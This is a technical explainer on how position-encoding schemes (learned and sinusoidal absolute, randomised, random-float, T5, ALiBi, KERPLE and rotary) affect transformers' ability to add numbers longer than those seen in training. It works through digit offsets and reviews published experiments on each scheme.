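# Position schemes for length generalisation in transformers, tested on arithmetic

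## Adding numbers digit by digit, and how a transformer locates a digit

Length generalisation is the ability of a trained model to give correct answers on inputs longer than any in its training data. Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models, are often poor at it, and researchers commonly study it with integer addition. The rule for adding is the same at every length, so anyone who can add three-digit numbers needs to learn nothing new to add thirty-digit ones. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that their models were accurate on the digit lengths in their training data but inaccurate beyond them. They concluded that the models had learned a mapping tied to those lengths rather than a flexible algorithm.

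A position scheme is any method of giving a transformer information about where tokens are in a sequence. To add two numbers, the transformer has to pick out particular digits from a long sequence, and the position scheme largely determines whether it can still do so when the sequence gets longer.

### What attention computes

A tokeniser cuts the input into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. In small-model experiments on addition, each digit, plus sign and equals sign is usually its own token. The network turns every token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. It then produces a probability for every possible next token at each position in the sequence. Given "653 + 49 =", the model picks the most likely token to follow the equals sign, appends it to the sequence and runs again to get the next digit. The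 model therefore predicts each answer digit at the position of the token just before it.

Inside a layer, information moves between tokens only through attention. In the design of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, a layer has several attention heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. It then scores the match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$:

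$$\text{score}(i,j) = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each of the two vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from becoming too large when $d$ is large. The softmax function converts the scores into weights. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted average of the values. If one score is much larger than all the others, nearly all the weight goes to a single token and the head in effect copies from it. To locate a digit, the head must therefore give that digit's token a much higher score than any other token.

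A decoder, the kind of transformer that generates text, also has a causal mask. The mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. Each prediction can therefore use the two operands and the answer digits already written, but nothing after them.

The score formula does not depend on the values of $i$ and $j$ themselves, so swapping two tokens leaves the first-layer score for every pair of tokens unchanged. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) proves that if two questions contain the same tokens in a different order and end in the same token, a one-layer decoder with no position scheme must give both the same first answer token. For example, it must give "12 + 30 =" and "21 + 30 =" the same first digit, although the sums are 42 and 51. The paper calculates that such a model can get at most 6.2% of three-digit additions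 exactly right, 1% of four-digit additions and 0.13% of five-digit additions, and that rearranging the digits does not help. Deeper decoders avoid this limit because the causal mask lets each position attend to a different number of tokens, and later layers can use that difference.

### Where position can enter

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that almost every position scheme is a particular way of computing the dot product in the attention score. A scheme can change this computation in three places.

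One way to give a transformer position information is through the embedding. In absolute position embedding, the model adds a vector for each token's position to the token's embedding before the first layer, so queries and keys carry a mixture of the token's identity and position. If these vectors are learned, those for positions past the longest training sequence receive no training, as Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) point out in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*.

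A transformer can also encode position in the attention score. The embeddings stay as they are, and each layer adds to the score a number that depends on the distance between the two tokens. For instance, adding a strongly negative number at large distances keeps a head's weight on recent tokens, whatever those tokens are.

The remaining option, used by rotary positions, is to rotate the query and the key before taking their dot product, each by angles proportional to its own position. Turning both vectors by the same amount leaves the dot product unchanged, so position affects the score only through the difference between the two rotations, which depends on the distance between the tokens. The scheme is therefore relative, even though each rotation uses an absolute position.

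An attention head can find some tokens by content alone. A sum has only one plus sign, for example, so a head can find it by its embedding wherever it appears. To find the tens digit of a number, the network needs information about the order of the tokens, because a digit's value doesn't indicate its place, and a twenty-digit number contains each of the ten digits twice on average.

### What a sum demands

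Take 653 + 49. The school method writes the numbers one under the other and works from the right: 3 + 9 = 12, write 2 and carry 1; 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, write 0 and carry 1; 6 + 1 = 7. In general, number the columns from the units upward and let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the operand digits in column $k$ and $c_k$ the carry into it, with $c_1 = 0$. Then

$$t_k = a_k + b_k + c_k, \qquad s_k = t_k \bmod 10, \qquad c_{k+1} = \lfloor t_k / 10 \rfloor,$$

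where $t_k$ is the column sum and $s_k$ the answer digit.

Adding numbers digit by digit requires putting the right digits in the same column, which is called digit alignment, and then adding each column with its carry. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, split the task the same way and identify alignment as the main difficulty. A column sum has only 200 possible inputs (ten digits by ten digits by two carries), and a model can see all of them in short sums. The cases for alignment are unlimited, because each digit beyond the training length adds a column that no training example contained.

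Their error analysis fits this. Models trained on ten-digit sums and tested on eleven digits often added digits next to the correct ones. General language models make similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum produced by shifting one operand by up to ten places. For example, shifting 555555 one place to the left before adding 123456 gives 5679006 instead of 679011. Their other main category was the close carry error, in which a model carries when the column sum is 9 or fails to carry when it is 10. Together, the two categories accounted for between 55.6% and 92.4% of the mistakes made by six models from 2024 and 2025. This is weaker evidence about position schemes than the small-model result, because these systems often put several digits into one token, but it does suggest that alignment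 and carrying are the right parts to separate.

Computing the carry also requires aligning digits. To determine whether column $k-1$ sends a carry into column $k$, a model can use the two operand digits in column $k-1$ and the answer digit it has already written there. There is a carry exactly when the two operand digits add up to more than that answer digit. In 653 + 49, the tens digits add up to 9, which produces a carry only if one comes in from the units column. The written answer digit is 0, which is less than 9, so there must have been a carry. Cho and colleagues inspected a trained one-layer, two-head model that used their position scheme and found one head attending to the two digits needed for the column sum and the other to the three needed for the carry.

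### Reversing and padding

The carry rule above assumes that the model writes the units digit first. In ordinary notation, the model writes the most significant digit first, and that digit can depend on every digit of both operands. For example, 4444 + 5555 is 9999, but increasing the first operand by one changes every digit of the answer, giving 10000. Lee and colleagues state as a lemma that an algorithm that outputs the most significant digit first needs access to all digits of both operands from the start, while one that outputs the units digit first needs only two digits and a carry at each step.

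*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes a shortcut for left-to-right addition that predicts each carry from only the next column to the right. If the two digits there sum to 10 or more, there will be a carry, and if they sum to 8 or less, there will not. If they sum to 9, the carry depends on columns further to the right. With random digits, one column in ten sums to 9. A model that has learned only this shortcut will get many short sums right, but longer sums are more likely to include a 9 where the shortcut can't determine the carry.

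Lee and colleagues therefore trained on the reversed format, in which the answer starts with the units, so 128 + 367 = 495 is written as 128 + 367 = 594. Their model was a decoder with six layers and about 10.6 million parameters, trained to add numbers with up to three digits. With ordinary notation, accuracy stayed a little above 85% even after 10,000 training examples. With the answer reversed, the model went from failing to adding almost perfectly somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. Both results are for lengths inside the training range, so they show that the reversed format is easier to learn, but not whether it helps with longer sums.

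Reversal makes a simple local rule available, but models do not necessarily learn it in the order a pupil would. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports experiments with four addends below 1,000 in which the models mastered the most significant digits before the less significant ones during training, even with both operands and answer reversed. The explanation that reversal works because the model now adds as people do may therefore be too simple.

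Zero-padding is the other common change of format. It fills the shorter operand with leading zeros to match the length of the longer one and writes the answer with one more digit than that, so 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653 + 049 = 0702. If the digits of each number are also reversed, this becomes 356 + 940 = 2070. Padding makes the layout regular, because the padded operand length $n$ alone determines it.

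### Counting the distance to a digit

With the layout fixed, one can work out exactly how far back a head has to reach. Call the distance from the predicting token to a digit it depends on the offset. Write both operands and the answer with the units first. Digit $k$ of the first operand stands at position $k$. The plus sign is at $n+1$, digit $k$ of the second operand at $n+1+k$, and the equals sign at $2n+2$. Answer digit $k$ comes at $2n+2+k$, and the token that predicts it is one place earlier, at $2n+1+k$. Subtract, and the offsets are

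$$(2n+1+k) - k = 2n+1 \quad\text{and}\quad (2n+1+k) - (n+1+k) = n.$$

For three-digit operands the model must reach back 7 tokens and 3 tokens, for every answer digit alike. For twenty-digit operands the distances are 41 and 20. (The carry needs the previous column too, whose operand digits lie one token further back in each case. The previous answer digit is the predicting token itself.)

So the offsets are constant within a sum but grow with its length, which is a problem for a head that scores by distance. If the head was trained on sums of one to twenty digits, the correct offsets to the first operand were 3, 5, 7 and so on up to 41. A twenty-one-digit sum needs an offset of 43, which was never the correct offset in training. If the model uses the twenty-digit offsets instead, it reads digit $k+2$ of the first operand and digit $k+1$ of the second. Such errors would look much like the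 neighbouring-digit mistakes that Zhou and colleagues saw, though their analysis does not show that the mistakes arose this way.

Lee and colleagues kept the operands in normal order and reversed only the answer. Digit $k$ of the first operand, still counting from the units, is then at position $n+1-k$, and digit $k$ of the second is at $2n+2-k$. The offsets become $n+2k$ and $2k-1$. In a three-digit sum, the model has to look back 5 and 1 tokens for the units, 7 and 3 for the tens, and 9 and 5 for the hundreds. Both offsets grow by two at each step because the model's position in the answer moves one token to the right while the operand digits it has to read move one token to the left.

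| Format, operands padded to $n$ digits | Offset to first operand | Offset to second operand | $n = 3$ | $n = 20$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything units first | $2n+1$ | $n$ | 7 and 3 | 41 and 20 |
| Only the answer units first | $n+2k$ | $2k-1$ | from 5 and 1 to 9 and 5 | from 22 and 1 to 60 and 39 |
| Nothing reversed, answer padded to $n+1$ digits | $2n+2$ | $n+1$ | 8 and 4 | 42 and 21 |

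Ordinary notation with a padded answer, in the bottom row, also has constant offsets, but the carry makes it hard. Reversing only the answer makes the carry easier but loses the constant offsets, while reversing everything gives both advantages. The mixed format, with only the answer reversed, still partly suits a distance-based head. The offset to the second operand does not depend on $n$, so the first twenty columns of a longer sum reuse distances from training. The offset to the first operand does depend on $n$. In a twenty-one-digit sum, its units digit is 23 tokens back, a distance that in training leads to the tens digit of a nineteen-digit number.

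Zhou and colleagues also tried to avoid the problem by writing the two digits of each column side by side, in the form $a_1b_1, a_2b_2, a_3b_3 = s_1s_2s_3$. This aligned the operands with each other but not with the answer. Length generalisation did not improve, and the mistakes moved to neighbouring positions in the answer. The same counting may explain why. With a comma between columns, the offset from the predicting token to $a_k$ is $3n-2k+1$, which changes both with the length and from digit to digit.

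Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, also define the required offset as query position minus target position, and use it to sort tasks. Attending to the previous token has an offset of 1 at every length, while copying a string has an offset that grows with the string. By this measure, fully reversed addition belongs with copying. However, they place addition outside their main theorem because the theorem treats position in isolation, and the targets in addition depend on what the tokens are. Addition is therefore still possible with a growing offset. A network with several layers might count each digit's place from the plus or equals sign and match digits by that count. Index hints, which are extra tokens beside each digit that mark its significance, give the network this information directly. A designer can also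 change the position numbers so that digits of the same significance are no longer far apart.

### Measuring success

Most addition experiments report exact-match accuracy, the share of problems in which every answer digit is right. Some work uses a milder measure, such as the share of correct tokens, which *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports for reversed ten-digit addition. The gap between the two measures widens with length. If a model gets each digit right 99% of the time, independently, it will solve about 90% of ten-digit sums, which have eleven answer digits after padding, but only about 36% of hundred-digit sums. A small, steady error rate per digit can therefore explain a slow decline in exact match, but not a collapse one or two digits past the training range, which suggests something like lost alignment.

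Researchers often compare studies by extension ratio, the longest length solved divided by the longest length trained on. Zhou and colleagues trained models on numbers of up to 40 digits, and the models could add 100-digit numbers, a ratio of 2.5. They give ratios between 1.0 and 1.5 for four earlier studies. Cho and colleagues trained on up to 30 digits, and their models solved sums with 200-digit numbers, a ratio of 6.67.

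These ratios depend on what counts as solved and on the longest length tested. Zhou and colleagues took the best of ten training runs, which exceeded 98% accuracy at 100 digits, and stressed that other runs with the same settings did far worse. Cho and colleagues required the median run to exceed 95%, which better indicates what a single new run would achieve. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested only up to twice the training length, so no scheme in their comparison could have shown a ratio above 2. The main experiments of Cho and colleagues tested up to 200 digits. Models trained on up to 40 digits solved even the longest sums, so their ratio of 5 was the highest the tests could show.

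## Learned absolute positions on sums longer than those in training

In absolute position embedding (APE), which the transformer of Vaswani and colleagues used, the first layer receives the token's embedding $\mathbf{x}_t$ plus the vector $\mathbf{p}_t$ of its position $t$:

$$\mathbf{z}_t = \mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{p}_t$$

In learned APE, the position vectors are the rows of a table that starts out random and changes during training like the other weights. In sinusoidal APE, a fixed formula supplies them:

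$$p_{t,2k} = \sin\!\left(\frac{t}{10000^{2k/d}}\right), \qquad p_{t,2k+1} = \cos\!\left(\frac{t}{10000^{2k/d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the vector and $k$ indexes the pairs of entries. Each pair gives the coordinates of a point that moves around a circle as $t$ increases. The first pair goes around once about every six tokens and the slowest pair takes tens of thousands, so together the pairs distinguish all the positions in any ordinary sequence.

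To see what position vectors do to attention, write $W$ for the product of the query and key matrices. Leaving out the scaling factor, the first-layer score between a query at position $n$ and a key at position $t$ is

$$(\mathbf{x}_n + \mathbf{p}_n)^\top W (\mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{p}_t) = \mathbf{x}_n^\top W \mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{x}_n^\top W \mathbf{p}_t + \mathbf{p}_n^\top W \mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{p}_n^\top W \mathbf{p}_t .$$

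Only the last term depends solely on the two positions. If a head has to copy from three tokens back, whatever the tokens are, this term should be large when $t = n-3$ and small otherwise. A learned table starts with no relation between $\mathbf{p}_5$ and $\mathbf{p}_6$, so training has to produce the pattern from examples at each position. Sinusoidal vectors start with more structure, because their plain dot product, $\sum_k \cos\big((n-t)/10000^{2k/d}\big)$, depends only on the distance between the positions. The last term also includes the learned matrix $W$, however, which need not preserve this property.

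### Positions that receive no gradient

Singh and colleagues show that a learned table contains no information about the task at positions beyond those used in training. If the training sequences have at most $L_{\max}$ tokens, at positions 0 to $L_{\max}-1$, the vector $\mathbf{p}_j$ of any later position is never used in training. Its gradient, which determines how the optimiser changes it, is therefore exactly zero at every step. The vector stays at its random starting value or, if the optimiser uses weight decay (a small shrinkage of the weights at each step), shrinks towards zero.

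Suppose a head has learned to copy from $K$ tokens back. In a sequence longer than $L_{\max}+K$, both the query position and the target position are untrained, so no learned term favours the target. The trained positions still have vectors that attract attention, and the head tends to attend to one of them. It keeps attending to that position as the sequence grows, even though the target moves. Singh and colleagues call this position pinning.

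A test of the argument used a one-layer, one-head model with a vocabulary of 20 tokens. The model read a random sequence and had to output the token $K$ places before the last one. Training sequences were 8 to 16 tokens long. With $K=1$, accuracy averaged over eight training runs was 1.00 within that range and about 0.07 at test lengths from 20 to 48. Guessing would give 0.05. An otherwise identical head with rotary positions kept most of its accuracy at the longer lengths.

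The pinned position was easiest to see with $K=2$. In the longest training sequences the last token is at position 15, so the target is at 13. With strong weight decay, the head's preferred position on longer inputs averaged 12.7. Without weight decay it averaged 7.3 and varied more between runs. Accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.10 either way.

Singh and colleagues also tried to repair the trained model without retraining it. They stretched the position table over the longer sequence by interpolation, reused the last trained vector for every later position, and rescaled the position indices. All three left accuracy at 0.05 or 0.06. Stretching and rescaling change the spacing between neighbouring tokens' positions, so a head that has learned to attend two tokens back attends to the wrong token. Reusing the last vector gives every token beyond the trained length the same position.

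A less artificial model failed in the same way, but more gradually. It had two layers and four heads, and its task was to output the whole sequence shifted by three places. After training on lengths up to 16, its accuracy per token was 0.66 at length 24, 0.51 at 32 and 0.37 at 48. The share of positions that had occurred in training was 0.67, 0.50 and 0.33 at these lengths. The model was still right at the positions used in training and close to guessing at the rest. An exact-match score would have been near zero at all three lengths, so when studies of addition report a sudden collapse, exact-match scoring may be hiding a more gradual decline.

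The sinusoidal formula covers every position, so there are no untrained rows, but later positions still give the network inputs unlike any in training. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, suggest that one source of harm is that position vectors span more independent directions as the sequence gets longer. Some of these directions held only information about the tokens during training, so position now interferes with content.

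### Two-digit sums in a three-digit layout

In a longer sum, many trained positions hold a different part of the sum than they did in training. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, isolated this effect by changing the layout of sums but not the numbers. A one-layer decoder with 16-entry vectors trained on all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, in the form 49+07=056. These sums contain all 200 possible column inputs. With learned APE, the decoder got 0.920 of them exactly right, averaged over five training runs. When Shintani padded the same numbers to three digits, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.0008.

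Untrained position vectors are only part of the problem with longer sums, because the model must also predict different digits from positions it has already learned. The sequence begins with a start token at position 0. In the two-digit layout, the equals sign is always at position 6 and the units digit of the answer at position 9, so the model learns to predict the units digit from position 8. In the three-digit layout, the equals sign is at position 8, and the model must predict the leading digit of the answer from there. It predicts the last two digits from positions 10 and 11, which never occurred in training.

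Shintani compared learned APE with five alternatives. The mixed-layout model also used learned APE but was trained on the same sums in both layouts. Three models used position schemes that build in the structure of addition, for instance by giving digits of equal significance the same position. The last had no position scheme. All scores in the table are averages over five runs. "Characters right" is the share of answer characters that the model predicted correctly when given the correct preceding characters.

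| Position family | Two-digit layout, exact match | Same sums in three-digit layout, characters right | Same sums in three-digit layout, exact match | True three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned absolute | 0.9200 | 0.201 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |
| Learned absolute, both layouts in training | 0.5886 | 0.854 | 0.4426 | 0.0000 |
| No positions | 0.0944 | 0.081 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
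| Shared positions for equal significance | 0.7990 | 0.332 | 0.0000 | 0.0022 |
| Symmetry-aware | 0.7482 | 0.357 | 0.0000 | 0.0006 |
| Digit-aware | 0.4288 | 0.133 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |

Only training on the longer layout helped much, and after that training the test doesn't measure generalisation to an unseen length. Two of the structured schemes got more characters right than learned APE, but they got almost no whole answers right.

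The test was severe, which weakens this apparent evidence against structured positions. Shintani acknowledges using simplified versions of the published schemes. Except in the mixed-layout condition, the model was trained on sums of exactly one length, so nothing in training discouraged it from relying on that length. Cho and colleagues, whose coupled positions carried over from 30 digits to 200, trained on every length from 1 to 30. Shintani's model was also so small that, with most of the schemes, it did not fully learn even the two-digit sums. The table is good evidence that a suitable position scheme does not make up for training on a single length, but weak evidence about how the schemes compare when lengths vary.

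Repairing the layout exposed errors in carrying. No sum of two-digit numbers exceeds 198, so the hundreds digit in training was always the carry from the tens, either 0 or 1, and the model had learned to write the carry there. For 241+320 it would favour a 0 in the hundreds place, where the answer has a 5. Shintani found this preference on all three sets of probe sums by measuring the scores the model assigns to the possible next characters. Extra training on familiar sums did not remove it. Extra examples aimed at the hundreds digit reversed it, but exact match was still only 0.025 to 0.045, because the model now often got the upper two digits right and the lower two wrong.

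Examples that taught the lower digits together with correct upper ones raised exact match to between 0.54 and 0.70, depending on the type of carry, compared with 0.31 to 0.42 for an equal amount of control data. In a larger model with two layers, the same treatment gave 0.72 to 0.75. When that model got the upper two digits right but the answer wrong, the tens digit was the only error in 95% to 97% of cases. It tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. Each of these repairs added training data aimed at a known error, so the later scores show what more data can fix. They also suggest that a model with a better position scheme could still fail on longer sums if the short sums in its training never required it to learn what an upper digit means.

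### Randomised positions

If untrained vectors are the problem, one remedy is to train them without using longer sequences. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (*Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, 2023) do this by changing the position IDs, the integers from which the model gets its position vectors. They fix a maximum ID $L$ much larger than the training length. For each training sequence of $n$ tokens, they draw $n$ different integers between 1 and $L$ at random, sort them in increasing order and assign them to the tokens. They do the same with longer sequences at test time.

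Take 653 + 49 with both operands padded and everything written units first, which gives 356+940=2070. It has 12 tokens. With $L = 40$, one possible draw is this:

| Token | 3 | 5 | 6 | + | 9 | 4 | 0 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Randomised ID | 3 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 19 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 33 | 37 | 40 |

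Each training example gets a newly drawn set of position IDs. Over many examples, every ID up to 40 appears, even though no training sequence has more than 12 tokens. A 30-token sequence at test time therefore uses only trained position vectors.

Ruoss and colleagues set $L$ to 2,048, trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens and tested on lengths from 41 to 500. A 40-token sequence uses about 2% of the available IDs, so each vector still gets regular updates over thousands of training steps. Across 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or sorting, randomising the positions improved accuracy on unseen lengths by 12% on average. Sorting the IDs also mattered, because unsorted IDs contain no information about the order of the tokens.

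Randomised positions gave only a small gain on binary addition, raising accuracy from 49.8% to 61.7% with learned vectors and from 49.8% to 64.4% with sinusoidal ones. Accuracy here is the share of individual output symbols that are correct, and guessing a bit is right half the time, so the ordinary schemes had learned nothing that carried over to longer sums. The models with randomised positions had learned something that carried over, but not a working method of addition. If each bit is right 62% of the time, independently of the others, a twenty-bit answer is entirely correct less than once in ten thousand attempts.

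The method also needs a maximum chosen in advance. A sequence with more than $L$ tokens has more tokens than there are IDs.

### Random Float Sampling

Shimizu and colleagues remove this limit by drawing real numbers instead of integers. In Random Float Sampling, each training sequence of $n$ tokens gets $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted in increasing order. At test time the spacing is even. With $n_{\text{tr}}$ for the training length and $n_{\text{in}}$ for the length of the input, token $i$ has the position

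$$p_i = \frac{2i-1}{2\max(n_{\text{tr}}, n_{\text{in}})} .$$

The method then multiplies all positions by a constant, 1,000 in most of the experiments. If the training length is 20, a 20-token input gets the positions 25, 75, 125 and so on, while a 40-token input gets 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and so on. Tokens in longer inputs are closer together within the same range, and the random gaps in training prepare the model for different spacings. Sinusoidal and rotary schemes accept fractional positions, but a learned table does not because it has rows only for whole-number positions.

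The experiments used a 12-layer decoder and several tasks from the comparison by Kazemnejad and colleagues. On copying, a model trained on up to 20 items using sinusoidal positions with random floats kept about 80% exact match at twice the training length. A model with no position scheme fell to around 20% at one and a half times the training length. However, the random training positions have to be spaced similarly to the test positions. When Shimizu and colleagues drew the training positions from a bell curve and left the test positions evenly spaced, accuracy on longer copying problems with rotary positions fell from 83.7% to 0.0%. It recovered to 81.9% when they spaced the test positions to match the bell curve.

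Random floats did best on every task except addition, where position interpolation did slightly better. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 8 digits and were tested on up to 16, with the digits in their usual order. Interpolation gives the model consecutive integers in training and compresses the positions of longer inputs into the training range. Randomly drawn integers with a maximum of 512 often did badly even at the training lengths, which Shimizu and colleagues attribute to slower learning. They also tried random floats with ALiBi, a fixed penalty on distance. This improved on plain ALiBi in every task, but on addition it did worse than using no position encoding.

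One of the remaining errors they show is on 50 + 60187731105, where the model with random floats wrote an answer ending in 555 instead of 155. It copied the first eight digits of the long operand correctly, then went wrong just before the two digits where the short operand is added. The same model with ordinary rotary positions went wrong two digits earlier. A single example is weak evidence, but we would expect position errors near the end of a long number if the model represents the order of the digits but not their exact positions.

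### Why training every vector is not enough

Like random gaps, consecutive IDs that begin at a random number train the whole table. A 12-token sum might have the IDs 17 to 28 in one example and 203 to 214 in another. Cho and colleagues call this random-start APE and tested it as a baseline for their own method. After training on up to 30 digits, it generalised poorly on addition and was not reliably better than using no position scheme, even though every vector had been trained. On copying and reversing strings of digits, it failed as soon as the strings were longer than the 40-digit maximum in training. One-layer models with random-start APE had trouble learning even the training sums.

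Part of the difficulty is that a rule learned at one position in a learned table may not hold at another. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, prove that, for all but a negligible set of weights, moving part of a sequence to later absolute positions changes the attention scores inside that part. They also tested public language models by adding a constant to every position index. A shift of 256 lowered accuracy by up to 0.52 in models with absolute positions, but changed it by at most 0.0003 in models with rotary positions or ALiBi. Random starts expose a model to such shifts, but it must still learn from examples, for every part of the table, to treat shifted sequences alike, which a relative scheme does by construction.

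Even a model that learned this perfectly would encounter new pairs of positions in a longer sum. In random-start APE, two IDs appear in the same training sequence only if they are closer together than the sequence is long. A 30-digit sum in the format of Cho and colleagues, who padded the operands and reversed only the answer, has about 95 tokens, so no training example contained two IDs 200 apart. In a 200-digit sum, the offset to the first operand is $n+2k$ for digit $k$, as counted earlier, so even the nearest digit the model needs from that operand is 202 tokens back. Both position vectors have been trained, but never together, so training has not fixed the value of $\mathbf{p}_n^\top W \mathbf{p}_t$ for that pair. The zero-gradient argument also applies, in a weaker form, to pairs of positions.

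Randomised positions deal with this, because IDs that are far apart often occur in the same short sequence. However, the difference between two IDs no longer gives the exact offset in tokens. In the draw for 356+940=2070 above, the model predicts the units digit of the answer at the equals sign, which has ID 28, and the units digit of the second operand has ID 13, a distance of 15. For the tens, the corresponding IDs are 30 and 19, a distance of 11, and for the hundreds they are 33 and 26, a distance of 7. The second operand's digit is three tokens back each time. A head that had learned to go back 15 IDs would find the right digit for the units, but for the hundreds it would go back to ID 18, and the nearest token, with ID 19, is the tens digit.

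Every random draw of position IDs preserves the order of the tokens, because a later token always gets a higher ID. The random gaps between IDs don't harm a task that only requires knowing which of two tokens comes first, but addition requires finding the one digit in the right column.

The size of the blur follows from the statistics of random draws. If a sequence has $m$ tokens, the distance between the IDs of two tokens that are $K$ places apart has the mean and variance

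$$\mu = \frac{K(L+1)}{m+1}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{K(m+1-K)(L+1)(L-m)}{(m+1)^2(m+2)} .$$

A twenty-digit sum with every number padded and written units first has 63 tokens, and the second operand is 20 tokens back. With $L = 2048$, the ID distance to the correct digit averages 640, with a standard deviation of 116. Neighbouring tokens are only 32 apart on average, so the typical error from judging by ID distance is between three and four columns. For a hundred-digit sum, it is between seven and eight.

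By the same formula, the average ID distance approaches a third of $L$ as the sums get longer, because the sequence has $3n+3$ tokens and the offset is $n$. The distance goes from 640 at twenty digits to 674 at a hundred. The offset therefore spans a nearly constant share of the ID range even as the sum gets longer, provided that the draw covers the whole sequence, including the answer. A head can learn roughly where to attend at any length, but it needs some other way to find the exact column.

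A deeper network may be able to count tokens with the help of the causal mask, or match on content. Matching on content could explain why copying worked so well for Shimizu and colleagues, whose strings consisted largely of words. A model can often find its place in such a string by looking for the word it has just written and copying the next one. This method fails in a long number because each digit occurs many times. Zhou and colleagues did use randomised positions when they generalised from 40 digits to 100, but they combined them with index hints and with FIRE, a learned relative bias.

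## Relative biases and rotary positions in a single attention head

The T5 bias, ALiBi and KERPLE are relative biases. Each adds to the attention score a number $b$ that depends only on the distance $\delta = i-j$ from the query back to the key:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b(\delta)$$

They differ in the function $b$. Rotary positions have no such separate term.

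### Biases that depend on distance

The T5 bias takes its name from a Google language model. Each head learns 32 numbers, and the distance determines which one it adds to the score. Chi, Ramadge and colleagues (2022), in *KERPLE*, describe the rule. Distances below 16 each have their own number, and longer distances share numbers in groups that get wider:

$$\text{index}(\delta) = \begin{cases} \delta & \delta < 16 \\ \min\!\left(31,\; 16 + \left\lfloor 16\,\dfrac{\ln(\delta/16)}{\ln 8} \right\rfloor\right) & \delta \ge 16 \end{cases}$$

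(Their paper prints the second line without the added 16. This looks like a misprint, since distance 16 would then share a number with distance 0.)

In a three-digit sum with all numbers written units first, the two digits to be added are 3 and 7 tokens back, and each distance has its own bias value. In a twenty-digit sum, they are 20 and 41 tokens back. Distance 20 shares a value with 19, and 41 shares one with every distance from 40 to 45, so a head that relied on this bias alone could not distinguish the right digit from its neighbours. All distances of 113 tokens or more share one value.

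ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", has nothing to learn:

$$b(\delta) = -m\,\delta$$

The slope $m$ is fixed in advance and differs between heads. In the usual recipe, head $h$ of $H$ has slope $2^{-8h/H}$. With a slope of ½, a token 3 places back loses 1.5 from its score and a token 7 places back loses 3.5. If their contents match the query equally well, the nearer token gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as much weight.

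KERPLE has two main versions, both with positive parameters $r_1$ and $r_2$ that each head learns:

$$b(\delta) = -r_1\,\delta^{\,r_2} \;\; (r_2 \le 2) \qquad\text{or}\qquad b(\delta) = -r_1 \ln(1 + r_2\,\delta)$$

ALiBi is the power version with $r_2 = 1$. In the logarithmic version with both parameters set to 1, the bias is −1.39 at distance 3 and −2.08 at distance 7, so the nearer token gets only twice the weight. Chi and colleagues chose these functions because adding a large enough constant turns each into an inner product, like the rest of the attention score. The constant never has to be computed, because it multiplies every term in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels when the terms are normalised.

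Chi and colleagues trained language models on sequences of 512 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 16,384. The logarithmic version predicted text better than ALiBi and rotary positions at every length. It also has far fewer parameters than the T5 bias, but they note that it can't learn a preference that rises and then falls with distance. That is a serious restriction for finding a digit 20 tokens back.

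### Rotary positions

Rotary positions (RoPE) split the query and the key into pairs of entries and treat each pair as a point in a plane. At position $i$, the scheme turns pair $p$ through the angle $i\,\theta_p$, usually with

$$\theta_p = 10000^{-2(p-1)/d}.$$

Let $R_i$ be the matrix that applies all these turns at position $i$. Transposing a rotation reverses it, and two rotations in a row add their angles, so

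$$(R_i\mathbf{q})^\top (R_j\mathbf{k}) = \mathbf{q}^\top R_i^\top R_j\,\mathbf{k} = \mathbf{q}^\top R_{j-i}\,\mathbf{k}.$$

The positions $i$ and $j$ remain only as a difference, which proves that the score depends on position through distance alone.

Suppose a pair of coordinates turns 30° per token, and the query and key both start at (1, 0). The query at position 5 has turned 150° and the key at position 3 has turned 90°, so the angle between them is 60° and their dot product is 0.5. At positions 25 and 23 they have turned 750° and 690°, so the angle and dot product are the same.

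To attend two tokens back, the head can learn a query that starts 60° behind the key. The score at distance $\delta$ is then $\cos(30°(\delta-2))$, which is 1 at distance 2 and 0.87 at distances 1 and 3. It is 1 again at distance 14, because the pair has made a full turn over the 12 extra tokens. Real heads have many pairs rotating at different speeds, and their sum reaches its maximum only at distances where they all peak.

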